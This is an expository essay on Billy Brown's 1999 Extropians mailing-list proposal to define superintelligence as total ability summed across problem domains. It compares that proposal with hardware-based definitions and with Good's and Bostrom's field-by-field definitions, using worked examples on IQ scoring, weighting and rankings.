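# Defining superintelligence by total ability across many problem domains

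## Ability tests, single scores and the Extropians mailing list

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the human level, but writers disagree about what "far beyond" requires. Billy Brown (1999) proposed one answer in *Intelligence, IE, and SI* on the Extropians mailing list, an internet discussion group. (IE stands for intelligence enhancement and SI for superintelligence.) He would add up a mind's scores on each relevant class of problem and call the mind superintelligent if the total were astronomically large. Other definitions require superiority in nearly every field taken separately, or consider only a mind's power to reach its goals. Some critics deny that a single scale could rank all minds.

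Brown wrote for readers who already knew the terms for minds above the human level and knew, at least roughly, what an IQ score was, so a newcomer needs to learn both.

### The list and its members

The Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Their name comes from "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who liked some of the members but distrusted their politics, traced the movement in *The Extropian Creed* to a magazine that Max More and T. O. Morrow started in 1988 with fifty copies. The email list followed in 1991. Goertzel called it "hugely active" and described the vast majority of Extropians as radical libertarians. The old list's archive contains about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a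 post on the forum LessWrong announcing a browsable edition.

The list's quality was uneven. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, credited it at its best with "sparkles of concentrated future shock", but also relayed the common complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Brown shared his definition there informally, as the opening part of an unfinished draft that he hoped to turn into a paper.

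Brown signed his messages with a Microsoft engineer's certification. Several people around him are better known. Hal Finney was a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP. Robin Hanson, an economist, held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics and had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden, kept an online glossary of the movement's terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, still a teenager when Brown posted, was working on plans for a "seed AI", a program that would rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky were still debating AI with More and the artist Natasha Vita-More.

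### Words for minds above the human level

The members needed new words because many of them expected new kinds of minds to exist soon. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the singularity. Members discussed the claim on the list for two weeks in September 1998, and Hanson later put fifteen of the posts on his website.

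Finney (1998) argued that humans might predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their thoughts. He was responding to a popular analogy in that debate, which compared people trying to understand posthumans to insects trying to understand people, and concluded that the attempt was hopeless. He thought the analogy proved less than people supposed, because an insect's behaviour embodies a crude model of the world, and within that model insects cope with humans fairly well. Butterflies flee large animals, including people, and lice and roaches have thrived among humans.

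Posts in the exchange differed on what counted as superhuman. Vinge considered a human mind copied into a computer and run faster only weakly superhuman, because the copied mind would not itself become much greater. Damien Sullivan argued that companies were already superintelligences, since they build Boeing 747s, which supposedly no one person can fully understand. Hanson had tried to hold everyone to Vinge's own concept, but he gave up when Vinge replied, concluding that the concept amounted to little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The word "superhuman" does not distinguish a sped-up person from an aircraft manufacturer, although their abilities are very different.

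The list did have more specific terms. The meaning of "posthuman" was fairly stable. More (2001), updating a lexicon he first compiled almost ten years earlier, defined posthumans as persons of "unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity". "Power" came from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and meant a posthuman being of tremendous intelligence. Brown (1999) used it in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI*, two months after posting his definition. He reasoned that if enhancing intelligence is easy, a single self-improving AI could quickly become a Power by itself, but if it is hard, there will never be a single Power, only a society of transhuman minds that improve themselves as a group. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, listed superintelligences and Powers as successive stopping points in a chain of enhancement, which would put a Power above a superintelligence.

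"Transhuman" was harder to define. The futurist FM-2030 had introduced it as shorthand for "transitional human". More's lexicon defined transhumans by their outlook and conduct, as people who actively prepare to become posthuman and take every current option for self-enhancement. Bostrom (1999), in *Re: "Post-humanism"*, believed that the terminology had begun to settle. He compared the human or transhuman to an egg, the posthuman to a chicken, and a more advanced posthuman to a full-blown bird.

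List members were still arguing two years later. In an August 2001 thread called *Re: Heresy*, Yudkowsky (2001) objected that if the definition of "transhuman" covered people with contact lenses, the definition ought to change. He worried that, whatever the formal meaning, most people would hear "I am transhuman" as a boast, and the movement would descend into a "my group is better than your group" argument. In a second post half an hour later, Yudkowsky (2001) added that he considered the question open.

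Natasha Vita-More (2001) answered that a marathon runner with robotic legs, who communicates with them as part of his body, is certainly transhuman already. Eugene Leitl (2001) held that no transhumans existed yet. Sandberg (2001) judged by intention and action. He thought an artificial heart might make someone a cyborg, but not a transhuman unless it was part of a deliberate move towards further enhancement. He also found More's "every current option" a bit extreme, since he had no time for many of them. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) placed the transhuman between the human and the posthuman, and judged the concept too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine already qualify.

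Brown calls any entity transhuman if its total ability falls well beyond the human range, regardless of its prostheses or intentions. This differs from all of the usages above.

In *RE: Intelligence, IE, and SI*, Brown also gave rough figures for the steps from human to superintelligence. He told a puzzled reader that human IQs go up to about 200 or 250 and that transhumans would score from the high 200s to a few thousand, though the tests would mean less as scores moved beyond the human range. For a superintelligence, he replaced IQ with raw processing power, at least thousands of times that of a human brain.

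Yudkowsky (1997), in *Gaussian Humans*, had already described one way enhancement could upset such a scale. If surgeons connected the brains of 1,000 people to pocket calculators, a graph of calculating ability across the whole population would show the ordinary bell curve and a huge spike far to the right. Other alterations might add spikes on the left. Yudkowsky expected altered people to be "weird but not necessarily superior", and he suggested calling unaltered people "Gaussian", after the mathematical name of the bell curve.

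### How a test produces one IQ score

An intelligence test such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is a set of subtests. The test-taker does tasks such as defining words, repeating strings of digits, copying patterns with coloured blocks, and working out the missing piece in a grid of shapes. Each subtest gives a raw score, roughly the number of right answers, sometimes with extra credit for speed. Adding the raw scores would make little sense, because words defined and digits recalled have no common unit.

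The publisher gets round this by giving the test to a large sample of people who resemble the population, and recording how the raw scores spread within each age group. A person's raw score *x* then becomes a position relative to people of the same age:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is the average raw score in the age group and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores scatter around that average. The Wechsler tests express these positions on a scale with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, so a 13 on vocabulary stands for one standard deviation above one's peers. In this form the subtests share a unit, and the tester adds them up. A last conversion turns the sum *S* into an IQ:

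IQ = 100 + 15 × (*S* − *M*) / *D*

*M* and *D* are the mean and standard deviation of the sums in the sample. The numbers 100 and 15 are conventions. (Publishers in practice read the result off tables, which also smooth the distribution into a bell shape, but the arithmetic is close to this.)

The value of *D* depends on how strongly the subtests correlate. Suppose ten subtests have an average correlation of 0.5 between pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The sums then have a standard deviation of 3 × √(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 22. Someone who scores 13 on all ten has a sum of 130 against an average of 100, which gives an IQ of about 120. This is higher than the 115 that corresponds to one standard deviation, because scoring 13 or more on all ten subtests is rarer than doing so on any one of them. If the subtests were uncorrelated, the same scores would give an IQ of about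 147.

An IQ is therefore a statement about where a person stands among other people. A score of 130 puts someone ahead of roughly 98 in every 100, and it does not mean thirty per cent more of anything than a score of 100. Brown's figure of 250 would lie ten standard deviations above the mean, where no sample contains anybody. (Reported scores above 200 mostly come from an older method, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age.)

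The correlations among subtests are also the source of the general factor, or *g*. Finney raised it in his reply to Brown, *Re: Intelligence, IE, and SI*, where he wrote that people who are better at some mental skills tend to be better at others, with considerable variation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed summarising this tendency with a single factor. In the simplest version, a person's standard score on test *i* equals λ*ᵢg* + *eᵢ*, where *g* is the same for all of that person's tests, the loading λ*ᵢ* expresses how closely test *i* tracks *g*, and *eᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. Statisticians estimate the loadings from the observed correlations. The resulting *g* describes how people in a population differ from one another, and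 it need not correspond to any one thing in the brain. It also differs from a total score, which a tester can compute for any battery, even one whose subtests are uncorrelated.

### Ranking people with different strengths

Brown's proposal applies the adding step to minds of every kind. It starts from an ability profile, which lists an entity's level of ability in each problem domain. A problem domain is a class of problems that require the same kind of skill. An example with two domains and three imaginary people shows the difficulty.

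| | Planning | Face recognition | Plain sum | Sum with faces counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Boris | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Clara | 10 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

Clara is better than Anna and Boris in both domains, planning and recognising faces, so she can be ranked first without combining scores. Anna is better than Boris at planning but worse at recognising faces, so ranking the two of them requires a rule for combining their scores.

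The commonest rule is a weighted sum. Each domain gets a weight, a number for how much it counts, and the total is

*T* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *wₙaₙ*

where *a*₁ to *aₙ* are the levels in the profile and *w*₁ to *wₙ* are the weights. Anna leads by four points in planning and trails by three in faces. She therefore comes out ahead as long as face recognition counts for less than four-thirds as much as planning, and behind once it counts for more. Nothing in their abilities has changed between the last two columns of the table.

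The scores themselves can cause the same trouble. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores has meaning, not the size of the gaps between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, for example, because first and second place may be a second or an hour apart. If the face-recognition scores are also ordinal, we could equally well write Boris's 6 as a 10 and Clara's 7 as an 11, because everybody stays in the same order. Boris's plain sum would then rise to 15, putting him ahead of Anna even though his ability to recognise faces hasn't changed.

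If Clara is ahead of Anna in every domain, her total is higher whatever positive weights one picks, and relabelling the scores without changing their order cannot reverse her lead. But such clear cases become rare as the number of domains grows. If two minds are evenly matched and their results in different domains are independent, the chance that one of them wins all ten of ten domains is 1 in 512. The chance is higher if abilities are correlated.

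By early 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list had defined superintelligence in two ways. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ: superintelligence*, required an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Less than six months later, Brown defined it by total ability across many problem domains.

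## Superintelligence as total ability across problem domains

Brown needed a definition before he could discuss enhancing intelligence. In December 1998 he had written about people with "Transhuman IQ" and about "proto-SIs" without saying where either category began. He meant his post of 27 January 1999 to provide that groundwork. He planned two more instalments, one on a theory of enhancement and the other on its implications for AI and superintelligence.

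### From computation to a total

Brown starts by assuming that minds arise from complex computation in physical matter, without any special thought-substance or supernatural forces. He considers this assumption reasonable but "highly controversial", and warns that if it is wrong, the rest of his analysis is meaningless. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that there is no hidden ceiling on how complex a mind can become. Physics imposes limits, such as the speed of light, but he does not expect to come near them.

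The definition hardly depends on either assumption, since one could also total the abilities of an immaterial soul. The assumptions matter because they make it possible for something to fall into the upper categories. If minds could not grow much beyond ours, the term "superintelligence" would be well defined but would not apply to anything.

Brown judges an entity by which kinds of problem it can solve and how well, regardless of whether it is "really" sentient or "really" intelligent in some intangible sense. This lets him compare brains, programs and hybrids of the two without settling what any of them experiences.

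Brown thought the number of problem domains was very large and possibly infinite. Some are related, so that skill in one helps with another, as algebra helps with physics. Others are independent and require completely different approaches. Humans normally have some minimum competence in a wide variety of domains, including sensory processing, social interaction, planning and logic, but nobody calls a person subhuman for being bad at one of them. Brown's example is the stereotypical genius who is technically brilliant but socially inept. People notice the ineptness but still consider the genius highly intelligent.

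His explanation is that people tacitly add up different abilities. On a graph with the abilities along the horizontal axis and the level of each on the vertical axis, intelligence in the ordinary sense is the area under the curve, distorted somewhat by people's ideas about which abilities are important. He thought this also explained why so many people take intelligence to be a single ability.

Finney pointed out that the graph should have columns instead of a curve, because cognitive skills are probably discrete. Brown agreed, and said that he had been picturing columns anyway. The correction makes the proposal tidier. A continuous curve would have to mean something at the points halfway between planning and face recognition, whereas columns can stand in any order without changing the area. If all the columns are equally wide, the area is the sum of their heights, and widening a column makes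 its ability count for more. This is the same weighted sum that ranked Anna and Boris, in a more compact form:

*T* = Σ *wᵢaᵢ*

Here *T* is again the total, *aᵢ* a level and *wᵢ* its weight. If human totals run from *L* to *U*, Brown's three categories are:

- human-equivalent: *T* lies between *L* and *U*
- transhuman: *T* is well beyond *U*
- superintelligent: *T* is astronomically large

The first post doesn't quantify "well beyond" or "astronomically", or specify whose totals set the human range. A range that extends down to the most severely impaired person might include a fairly limited program, while one that covers only typical adults will exclude some people.

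### Why add abilities up?

I think the obvious alternatives to total ability handle Brown's genius worse. Requiring adequate performance in every domain would exclude the genius, and counting only the best domain would rank a person who can do nothing except multiply large numbers alongside the greatest mathematicians. Total ability avoids both results, at least for ability profiles like those of real people.

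Defining superintelligence by total ability also doesn't require a mind to be built like ours. If a machine designed better drugs and aircraft than any human team but couldn't recognise a face because nobody had given it the means to, it would seem pedantic to deny that it was superintelligent. And total ability comes in degrees, so we can use it to track a mind through many small enhancements, none of which makes the mind superior at everything.

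Some gaps in a profile might not last, either. Three weeks before posting the definition, Brown described an AI "optimized for writing code and thinking about thought". He expected any human skill to be trivial for such a mind, because it could soon invent a skill it lacked if it had the necessary data. This is a good reason to overlook weaknesses in a mind that is strong in programming and learning. The reason doesn't apply to a mind whose only strength is arithmetic, but the formula treats the two alike.

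In an example of how the adding works, there are four domains, each with a weight of 1, and human totals run from 350 to 450.

| | Mathematics | Language | Social judgement | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Human B | 150 | 110 | 50 | 100 | 410 |
| Machine M | 1000 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 1050 |
| Machine N | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 520 |

Human B, Brown's inept genius, has half of A's social judgement but a slightly higher total. Both A and B are human-equivalent. N's total is 70 points above the top of the human range, which may or may not count as "well beyond" it. M's total is more than twice the highest human total, so if any total counts as transhuman, M's does.

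M therefore ranks far above N, although M is worse than both humans at language, social judgement and planning. N beats A at everything and loses to B only in mathematics. Small changes to the weights would not reverse the order, because N overtakes M only when mathematics has less than about two-fifths the weight of each other domain. If M's mathematics score rose to a million, M would presumably become a superintelligence without improving at anything else.

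Brown accepted cases of this kind. He ends his post by noting that even an SI need not have normal human ability in every domain, and that one could imagine an "idiot-savant" entity with little or no ability in some domains, "just as occurs in humans". The comparison with humans is limited, because B's best score is three times B's worst, while M's best is a hundred times its worst.

### Yudkowsky's two senses of "human-equivalent"

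The idea that a machine could reach the human level with an unhuman mixture of abilities appeared on the list before Brown's post. More had written that he was sure AI would reach the human level, but that an immediate move from there to drastically superintelligent thinkers seemed doubtful. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the answer depended on what "human-equivalent" meant.

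He had first taken More to mean an AI with all human abilities programmed into it. He argued that such an AI would already be well beyond human, because it would also have a computer's strengths, which he called the AI Advantage. In *Singularity Analysis*, the longer essay from which he took the post, Yudkowsky (1998) explains the idea by imagining a combination of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. This combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and an instant later have checked a million moves. Similarly, an AI might have a "codic cortex", a module that perceives program code as directly as our visual cortex perceives shapes. Yudkowsky compared human programmers, who have no such module, to people trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex.

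In the other sense, an AI has only "partial human consciousness", and the AI Advantage makes up the difference. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might stay at the human level for years, but no more than ten, if its hardware and the efficiency of its code were balanced in exactly the right way.

Brown's formula can express this second sense. An AI that scored 250 in mathematics, 70 in language, 20 in social judgement and 60 in planning would have a total of 400, the same as Human A. But Yudkowsky wrote that human consciousness and fast algorithms "combine synergetically", so that each makes the other more useful. The formula only adds scores and has no term for this interaction, so Kasparov's insight and Deep Blue's search speed contribute the same number of points whether one mind has both or two separate minds have one each.

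Weakness in one ability can also limit the growth of others. In an exchange with Hanson in December 1998, Brown argued that anyone who keeps enhancing one narrow ability will reach diminishing returns, because some other ability cannot handle the growing complexity of the design. This argument is about how abilities grow, so it doesn't contradict the sum. But it suggests that a self-improving mind would struggle to develop a profile like M's, since its poor planning would hinder improvements to its mathematics. That makes the awkward cases less likely, though an engineer could still build one directly.

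### A second definition, by hardware

One day after the first post, Brown described superintelligence differently in a reply to Finney, who had asked what "SI" stood for. He gave the same IQ ranges for humans and transhumans, but identified an SI by its raw processing power, which would at first be thousands of times that of a human brain and soon millions or billions. He admitted that it was hard to say what IQ this would amount to.

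So the threshold for superintelligence had moved from ability to hardware, while the categories below it still depended on test scores. The two kinds of threshold can easily give different results for the same mind. In his post of 7 January, Brown had guessed that doubling IQ might take two, ten, or even a hundred times the speed. If every doubling takes the same multiple, a thousandfold increase in speed raises an IQ of 100 to 100,000 at the lowest multiple, 800 at the middle one, and about 280 at the highest. The last two scores are in Brown's transhuman range, which started in the high 200s, so a mind with an SI's hardware could still have only a transhuman's score.

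Brown never settled on either definition. Brown (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, had already doubted that an AI could optimise its way to superintelligence without "SI-level hardware". But on 8 February 1999, in a further instalment called *Projections*, he wrote that an AI starting on hardware roughly equal to a human brain would eventually become an SI if each round of self-improvement made the next one possible. Reaching superintelligence through better software fits the ability definition. Eleven days later, he again emphasised hardware, telling another list member that an SI would be a mind running as software and that what mattered was having hardware vastly more powerful than the brain.

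The same message described two schools of thought. The "weak SI" school expected such a mind to think very fast and do many things at once without necessarily being any smarter than we are. The "strong SI" school expected the extra power to make it smarter too, an incredible genius at a hundred times normal brainpower and godlike at a million times. Both kinds of mind are superintelligent under the hardware definition, but the weak kind meets the ability definition only if the tests give enough weight to speed. Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction in the 1998 FAQ, where he observed that a dog's brain would not become equivalent to a human one however much it was sped up. A dog's brain run fast enough would still pass Brown's hardware test. I think this is a decisive objection to defining superintelligence by hardware, although hardware may still be a useful rough guide.

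Hardware did have one practical attraction, which was that people could estimate it. Jeff Davis, another member, asked in February whether 1999 technology could support a superintelligence with a thousand times as many synapses as a human, each firing a thousand times as fast. Brown was able to work out an answer. The fastest neural-network machine he knew of, the CAM-Brain Machine, could simulate 37 million simplified neurons at roughly human speed. He reckoned that many such machines, linked by a specially built network, might reach about 10¹² simplified neurons for several billion dollars. A human brain has around 10¹¹ neurons, and each probably does much more work than a simplified one. The whole installation would therefore only roughly match one brain, and a superintelligence was well out of reach. Nobody could do a similar sum for total ability, because, as Finney had objected, ability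 tests may have no clear meaning beyond the human range. (Brown's answer was to build an open-ended test for each ability.)

### What faster hardware does for each ability

The total had a job to do in Brown's larger argument. In December he had proposed a rough formula for the speed of technological progress:

progress per unit of time = (*R* × *P* × *I*) / (*T* × *C*)

In this formula, Brown used *R* for the resources available to each researcher, *P* for the number of researchers and *I* for their average intelligence. *T* here means the current level of technology, not total ability, and *C* is the time and effort that communication takes. Doubling *I* doubles the rate of progress, which only makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity, such as the area under the curve.

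Defining intelligence as a sum also simplified the study of enhancement. If general intelligence is "simply the sum of many different abilities", as Brown put it in Part 2, then it can rise only if particular abilities do, so he could ask how hard it is to improve each one. There were too many domains to examine separately, but he believed that nearly all the solutions found so far relied on a few problem-solving methods.

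One method is decision-tree search, which looks through possible actions and their consequences. Game-playing programs do this, and Brown thought that investment decisions, planning and physical dexterity could take the same form. There are usually too many possibilities to check, so programs use heuristics, which are rules about which options to examine. Another method is data transformation, which extracts significant information from a large amount of data, as in reading or recognising faces. Reaching basic competence takes a lot of work, but after that, performance depends mostly on hardware speed. The last method is the knowledge base, a store of solutions to earlier problems. Its value depends on the experience stored in it, and faster hardware only speeds up the lookup.

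Yudkowsky suggested widening "knowledge bases" to "similarity analysis", because a player who has learned the idea of a fork in chess can use it in other games or on a battlefield. In reply, Brown reduced his list to two real methods plus a way of storing their results. He conceded that imitating human abilities would take long chains of these methods, but he thought he could learn a lot about how the combination would improve with more computing power by knowing how its parts improved.

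Part 3 applied this to a mind running as software. Brown noted that faster hardware alone only makes such a mind think the same thoughts faster. Turning that speed into better answers requires modifying the software, which is trivial for decision trees and a reasonable engineering job for data transformation. With those modifications, he expected geometric increases in processing power to bring at least linear improvements in ability, so that each doubling of the hardware adds at least about the same amount.

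Search trees illustrate why extra hardware can bring such modest gains. If a game offers 30 moves at each turn, looking one turn further ahead means examining 30 times as many positions. A program therefore needs 30 times the hardware to look one extra turn ahead, and 900 times to look two. Brown expected some abilities to improve faster than this and others, such as playing noughts and crosses, to stop improving once the problem was solved.

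Under the linear minimum, hardware would have to become enormously faster to produce an "astronomical" total. Suppose each doubling in speed adds 10 points to every one of Human A's abilities. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, which raises A's total from 400 to 800, and a millionfold speed-up raises it to 1,200. Both totals are far beyond the human range in the example, but even 1,200 is barely above machine M's total.

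Two other techniques in Part 3 raise a difficulty for the ability profile. With "temporary specialization", a software mind puts most of its processing power into the problem it is working on. Brown thought this could be equivalent to running ten to a hundred times faster. With "long thought", it spends up to a thousand times longer than usual on a problem and reaches answers that would normally require a more intelligent mind. Such a mind has no fixed level of ability in each domain. Its planning score, for example, depends on how much of its processing power is free for planning and how long the tester will wait. Adding up its best score in every domain would overstate what it can do at any one time, so a fair comparison of totals would have to fix both the time and the computing power.

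### Does improvement run out?

Brown thought better software could be much more powerful than faster hardware, since fairly simple optimisations can improve performance by several orders of magnitude. But he called such improvement "self-limiting", because once programmers have applied all the known methods in a domain, they have to invent new ones, which takes great effort and produces erratic results.

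Yudkowsky objected the same day that this was known to hold only for an intelligence that stays constant. If an AI improves its own intelligence, each gain may let it see methods it could not see before. His essay from the previous September describes this loop in more detail. He treats intelligence as the product of the hardware's power and how efficiently the program uses it. A more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again.

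Whether the loop's gains grow without limit depends on how much each round adds. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If every round adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky predicted that the gains would vary, with long bottlenecks and sharp jumps between them. He guessed that the main bottleneck would come before the AI understood its own architecture.

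Hanson had argued from the historical record that growth would be slower. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and computers had made engineers more capable without speeding up the improvement of chips, because the design tasks had also become harder. Yudkowsky answered that the gains in these examples did not feed back into whatever produced them, since better chips do not give engineers better brains. This is a fair reply to the examples, but it doesn't show that growth with such feedback would run away. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his positive evidence was thin. He was extending a pattern from a short range around present levels of intelligence because he had no better-supported alternative.

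Brown conceded the main point, replying that his claim really applied only to human-level intelligence. He added that when one approach is exhausted, someone in a large population may eventually see the problem in completely different terms, which starts a new round of easy gains. He thought the key variable for a mind that can improve itself was its "initial set of abilities". He said he could spend decades optimising one of his own abilities with little result, but an AI made of algorithms should find the task much more tractable.

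Brown wanted to predict which minds would become superintelligent, and he concedes that this depends on which abilities a mind starts with. Two minds with the same total of 400 can have very different prospects if only one can rewrite its own code. The total does not show which abilities a mind has, so he needed the profile behind it for his forecast.

Brown relies on the profile in *Projections*. There he imagined an AI going online around 2020 on human-level hardware. It would be significantly better than the best humans at any task it could do, but an engineering AI might have no social abilities at all. If it could write AI programs, it could enhance itself, though it would still need real-world experiments to gain abilities in unfamiliar domains. He put its IQ at 200 to 300 after one round of optimisation, but could not say whether it would then keep improving or stall until faster hardware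 arrived. The same first round would take days instead of decades on hardware a thousand times faster, and minutes on hardware a million times faster. He found it hard to imagine an AI on the fastest of these reaching a bottleneck.

The dispute continues. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that automate AI research could become dramatically more capable on existing hardware through better software.

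*Projections* seems to have been the last instalment, and Brown does not appear to have written the paper he hoped to write. In September 1999 he still thought that everything depended on how hard intelligence was to understand and improve. He thought a slow course, in which enhanced humans had a good chance of staying in charge, was somewhat more likely than a rapid one that left humanity behind.

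## Superintelligence as superiority in nearly every field

Most writers now call a mind superintelligent if it is far ahead of humans in nearly every field. They compare it with humans one field at a time, rather than adding up its abilities across fields. The idea goes back to the 1960s, long before the Extropian mailing list began.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

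Good's best-known argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every such activity can design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. No such argument starts from a high total, because a mind could have an enormous total and still be hopeless at designing machines. (How far the explosion would run is a separate matter, and depends on the diminishing returns that Brown and Yudkowsky argued about.)

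Good expected machines to move quickly from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent because their brains have about three times as many neurons as ours, though his definition would also require them to be better than us at engineering.

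In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a softer requirement than "all". He specifically included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a purely technical genius would not qualify. Like Brown, he left open whether the intellect was conscious and what it was made of, which could be anything from a computer network to cultured brain tissue.

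With this definition, Bostrom could answer people who thought, as Damien Sullivan did, that companies were already superintelligent. Bostrom agreed that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can. But he argued that they aren't intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". An aircraft manufacturer might well count as superintelligent under Brown's sum, since its skill at building aircraft could make up for its inability to chat.

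In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the term to a much wider audience, Bostrom required a superintelligence to be far better than humans at cognitive tasks in "virtually all domains of interest". He wrote that the chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is only smart at chess.

Softening "all" to "nearly every" weakens Good's argument slightly, because designing machines could be one of the exceptions. A mind far ahead of us in nearly every science would probably also be better at designing machines, but this no longer follows from the definition.

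### What happens without a total

Comparing field by field is attractive mainly because it requires no common scale or weights. People who disagree about how much face recognition matters can still agree that Clara comes first, because she was better than Anna and Boris in both domains.

The drawback is that most pairs of minds can't be ranked. The four minds from the previous section make six pairs. Machine N beats Human A at everything, but in each of the other five pairs, each mind beats the other in at least one field.

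M had by far the highest total, but it clearly fails Bostrom's test because it beats humans in only one of four domains. N leads A by 30 points in every domain, so it passes a simple every-domain test against A. But against the best human in each domain, N loses in mathematics and leads by only 20 or 30 points elsewhere. Bostrom wanted an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, so N isn't superintelligent either.

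"Much smarter" also requires some measure of the gaps within each domain, though the definition never compares gaps between domains. An ordinal scale can show that N is ahead of A at planning, but not that it is far ahead.

The word "practically" is a bigger problem, because the number of exceptions depends on how finely we divide the fields. Suppose someone splits mathematics into 57 branches, with M far ahead in all of them, but counts language, social judgement and planning as one field each. M is then superior in 57 of 60 fields, or 95 per cent. This list is obviously bad, but to explain why, we have to say that language matters more than one branch of algebra, which means assigning weights again. Bostrom's later phrase "domains of interest" also implies weights, since a domain that interests nobody gets a weight of zero.

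Allowing exceptions can even make rankings go round in circles. In this example, one mind counts as better than another if it wins in at least two of three domains:

| | Planning | Face recognition | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mind Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mind Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y at planning and mathematics, Y beats Z at planning and face recognition, and Z beats X at face recognition and mathematics. Each mind beats another in two of the three domains, so the ranking forms a circle. Under a stricter rule, circles are still possible but need more minds. If the rule allows one exception in ten domains, ten minds can form one. These circles matter to someone like Brown, who wanted to follow a mind through many small enhancements, but they hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether a particular machine is far beyond humans.

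### Weak and strong superintelligence

In his 1998 FAQ, Bostrom warned that the distinction between weak superintelligence, which is only faster, and the strong kind might not be clear-cut. One reason is that a faster mind can use its extra time to learn, and so become more capable. A copy of an ordinary person's mind running at a thousand times normal speed would have the equivalent of about six weeks to think during a one-hour test, but would do no better than the original person on a test with no time limit. If it first spent three weeks alone with a library, however, it could study for the equivalent of 57 years, and might then beat most experts even without a time limit.

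Bostrom kept both ideas in his 2014 book, calling them speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence. He added collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A group could therefore qualify in principle, although today's companies and scientific institutions would not.

Doug Bailey, another member of the Extropians list, doubted that speed and quality were really different. Bailey (1998), in *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, imagined putting a superintelligence in a room in the year 1600 with everything then known about physics. (HI is his abbreviation for human-level intelligence, and >HI for an augmented one.) He expected it to work out general relativity before 1915, the year Einstein did. But since humans also worked out the theory, the superintelligence might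 be "more efficiently intelligent but not necessarily more profoundly intelligent".

Bailey couldn't think of anything a superintelligence could discover that humans would never reach with enough time and coaching. He recognised that this argument has a weakness, because we might be unable to identify such a discovery, just as a dog couldn't list the things that dogs will never understand.

### Bailey's Roman philosopher

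In the same post, Bailey imagined giving Bostrom's definition to a philosopher in Roman times and asking him to devise a test for members of the list. The members would know the scientific method and would solve problems with extraordinary efficiency. If they could bring their laptops, they could multiply 90-digit numbers without any visible working. Bailey thought the philosopher might well conclude that they were superintelligent, and that hunter-gatherers of 20,000 BCE would have even less doubt. He called this "virtual SI", and admitted that the idea was "empirically weak" and that he had written the post in one go.

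The philosopher might be harder to impress than Bailey supposed, because a Roman test of practically every field would surely include public speaking in Latin, and a programmer from 1998 would do badly at that. Bostrom's definition requires social skills and general wisdom, which gives it some protection against Bailey's example.

Bailey's underlying point still holds, though. The list members' brains were presumably no better than the philosopher's, and a child born in 1998 but raised in ancient Rome would have become an ordinary Roman. The visitors' advantage comes from knowledge and tools that other people built over centuries. Anyone using Bostrom's definition therefore has to specify which humans to compare the machine with and what those humans may use.

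Good had noticed a smaller version of this problem in chess. A machine could occasionally beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory, which he considered a "hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which would give 1,440 essentially different starting positions and make memorised openings useless.

Whether a machine counts as far ahead of humans can depend entirely on which tools the humans may use. A pocket calculator is far ahead of unaided humans at arithmetic. But if humans may use any tool, including the machine under test, they can copy its answers, and no machine could ever be far ahead of them. A sensible rule has to fall between these extremes, such as allowing only the tools that people had before the machine existed.

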